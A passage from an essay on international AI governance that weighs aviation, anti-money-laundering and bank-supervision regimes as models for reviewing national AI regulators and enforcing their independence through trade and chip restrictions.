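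Aviation and nuclear weapons control were easier in this respect. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers broadly agreed on what they wanted from those regimes, whereas their interests diverge on AI. Chernobyl gave many governments a reason to worry about the quality of Soviet regulators. Countries that use American and Chinese AI models have a similar reason to worry about American and Chinese overseers, but that does not give them any influence.

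Because few countries host leading AI developers, a handful of good reviews could cover most of those developers. For the same reason, few countries have the experts to carry out the reviews. American and British officials might end up reviewing each other repeatedly, as nuclear regulators sometimes do, but with far fewer colleagues watching.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players and using trade restrictions to draw in the rest. This is the most promising answer to the objection because it gives governments a reason to join even if they dislike the clause. Several international systems already work roughly this way.

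### Reviews that cost something

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes inspecting data centres, which would resemble weapons safeguards, from monitoring governments' own regulation. One body that does such monitoring is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits countries' aviation regulators and publishes how well each complies with ICAO standards.

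ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but its standards have force because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign regulators meet them. If a regulator falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues report that the European Union and China have adopted related policies. China, for instance, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the country that issued it meets at least ICAO's minimum standards. Because the FAA judges the regulator rather than the airline, even a well-run airline can lose access if its government neglects oversight. This gives airlines a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that do not meet international standards.

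Limited evidence suggests that this improves regulators. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped with training there, and ICAO later announced that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. But this is one case, reported by ICAO itself, and the training may have mattered more than the threat of lost flights.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, reviews its members' laws and separately judges whether those laws work, using eleven expected outcomes. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list to warn banks elsewhere to treat business with them as riskier. Judging results separately would be useful for AI oversight, because ministers can ignore a law protecting a regulator's independence. A list also reaches people who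 would never read a review. But a government that wants to leave the list quickly may concentrate on whatever the reviewers can count.

Trager and colleagues' best evidence for trade and financial penalties in general is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others. It found that international treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects, but that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This does not prove that the penalties caused the success, since governments may accept penalties mainly on subjects where they already agree. The finding also concerns treaties as a whole, so it is limited evidence of whether a penalty makes a minister give up control of a regulator.

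Bank supervision is the closest parallel to the draft clause. The Basel Committee, a group of banking authorities, publishes Core Principles for bank supervisors, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries against them. One principle concerns the supervisor's independence. Its criteria include a minimum term for the supervisor's head, removal only for reasons set out in law, and publication of those reasons. Governments have therefore accepted outside scrutiny of the head's tenure, which the nuclear Convention and the IAEA's main criteria for independence do not cover.

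A poor grade for a bank supervisor brings no automatic penalty, but it can worry investors and may lead foreign supervisors to examine the country's banks more closely. These pressures are real, but their effect is hard to measure, partly because governments often reform bank supervision after a crisis, when they would have acted anyway. Japan's nuclear reform after Fukushima raises the same doubt about the effect of peer review. Banking is therefore a better model for wording the clause, and aviation for enforcing it.

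### Putting a price on the minister's control

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. To be certified, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law. This is clever because governments usually hesitate to punish one another and hope that someone else will do it. Under this plan, the punishment would happen unless a government changed its law. The weakness is that if one large market left, the others might follow.

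In the imagined country, the government would now have, say, six months from the reviewers' report to move appeals to a court and give up its power to dismiss the director at will, or the national company would lose its foreign customers. The company, which the minister had protected, would then have a reason to ask him to give up control. He would probably agree, since the lost sales would hurt him more than the legal change.

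The threat of a trade ban would also make the review less honest. The host would have more reason to hide problems, and a reviewer whose country has a rival company would have a reason to be harsh. Nuclear regulators defend their private discussions by arguing that people admit more when less is at stake. The best compromise is probably to penalize only breaches that documents can prove, such as a minister's legal power to reverse decisions. Reviewers would publish their doubts about the March decision without triggering a penalty.

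Belfield relies on chip controls because they are easier to enforce at a border than software controls, but smugglers still evade them. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months before American authorities broke it up. Chip controls also cannot force the United States to comply, because its companies design most of the best chips and its government would have to enforce the ban.

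Only a large market could put pressure on Washington, and the European Union is the obvious candidate. But its AI Office belongs to a Commission department that promotes AI, so the office would fail the second paragraph of the draft clause, and the Commission could hardly shut out American models for a fault that its own overseer shares. Even if the Commission moved the office, a ban would hurt European companies that depend on those models almost as much as it hurt the American developers, and those companies would lobby against it. Restricting market access would therefore work best against medium-sized countries with an AI company that needs foreign customers, like the one in the example, and worst against the two countries that have most of the computing power.
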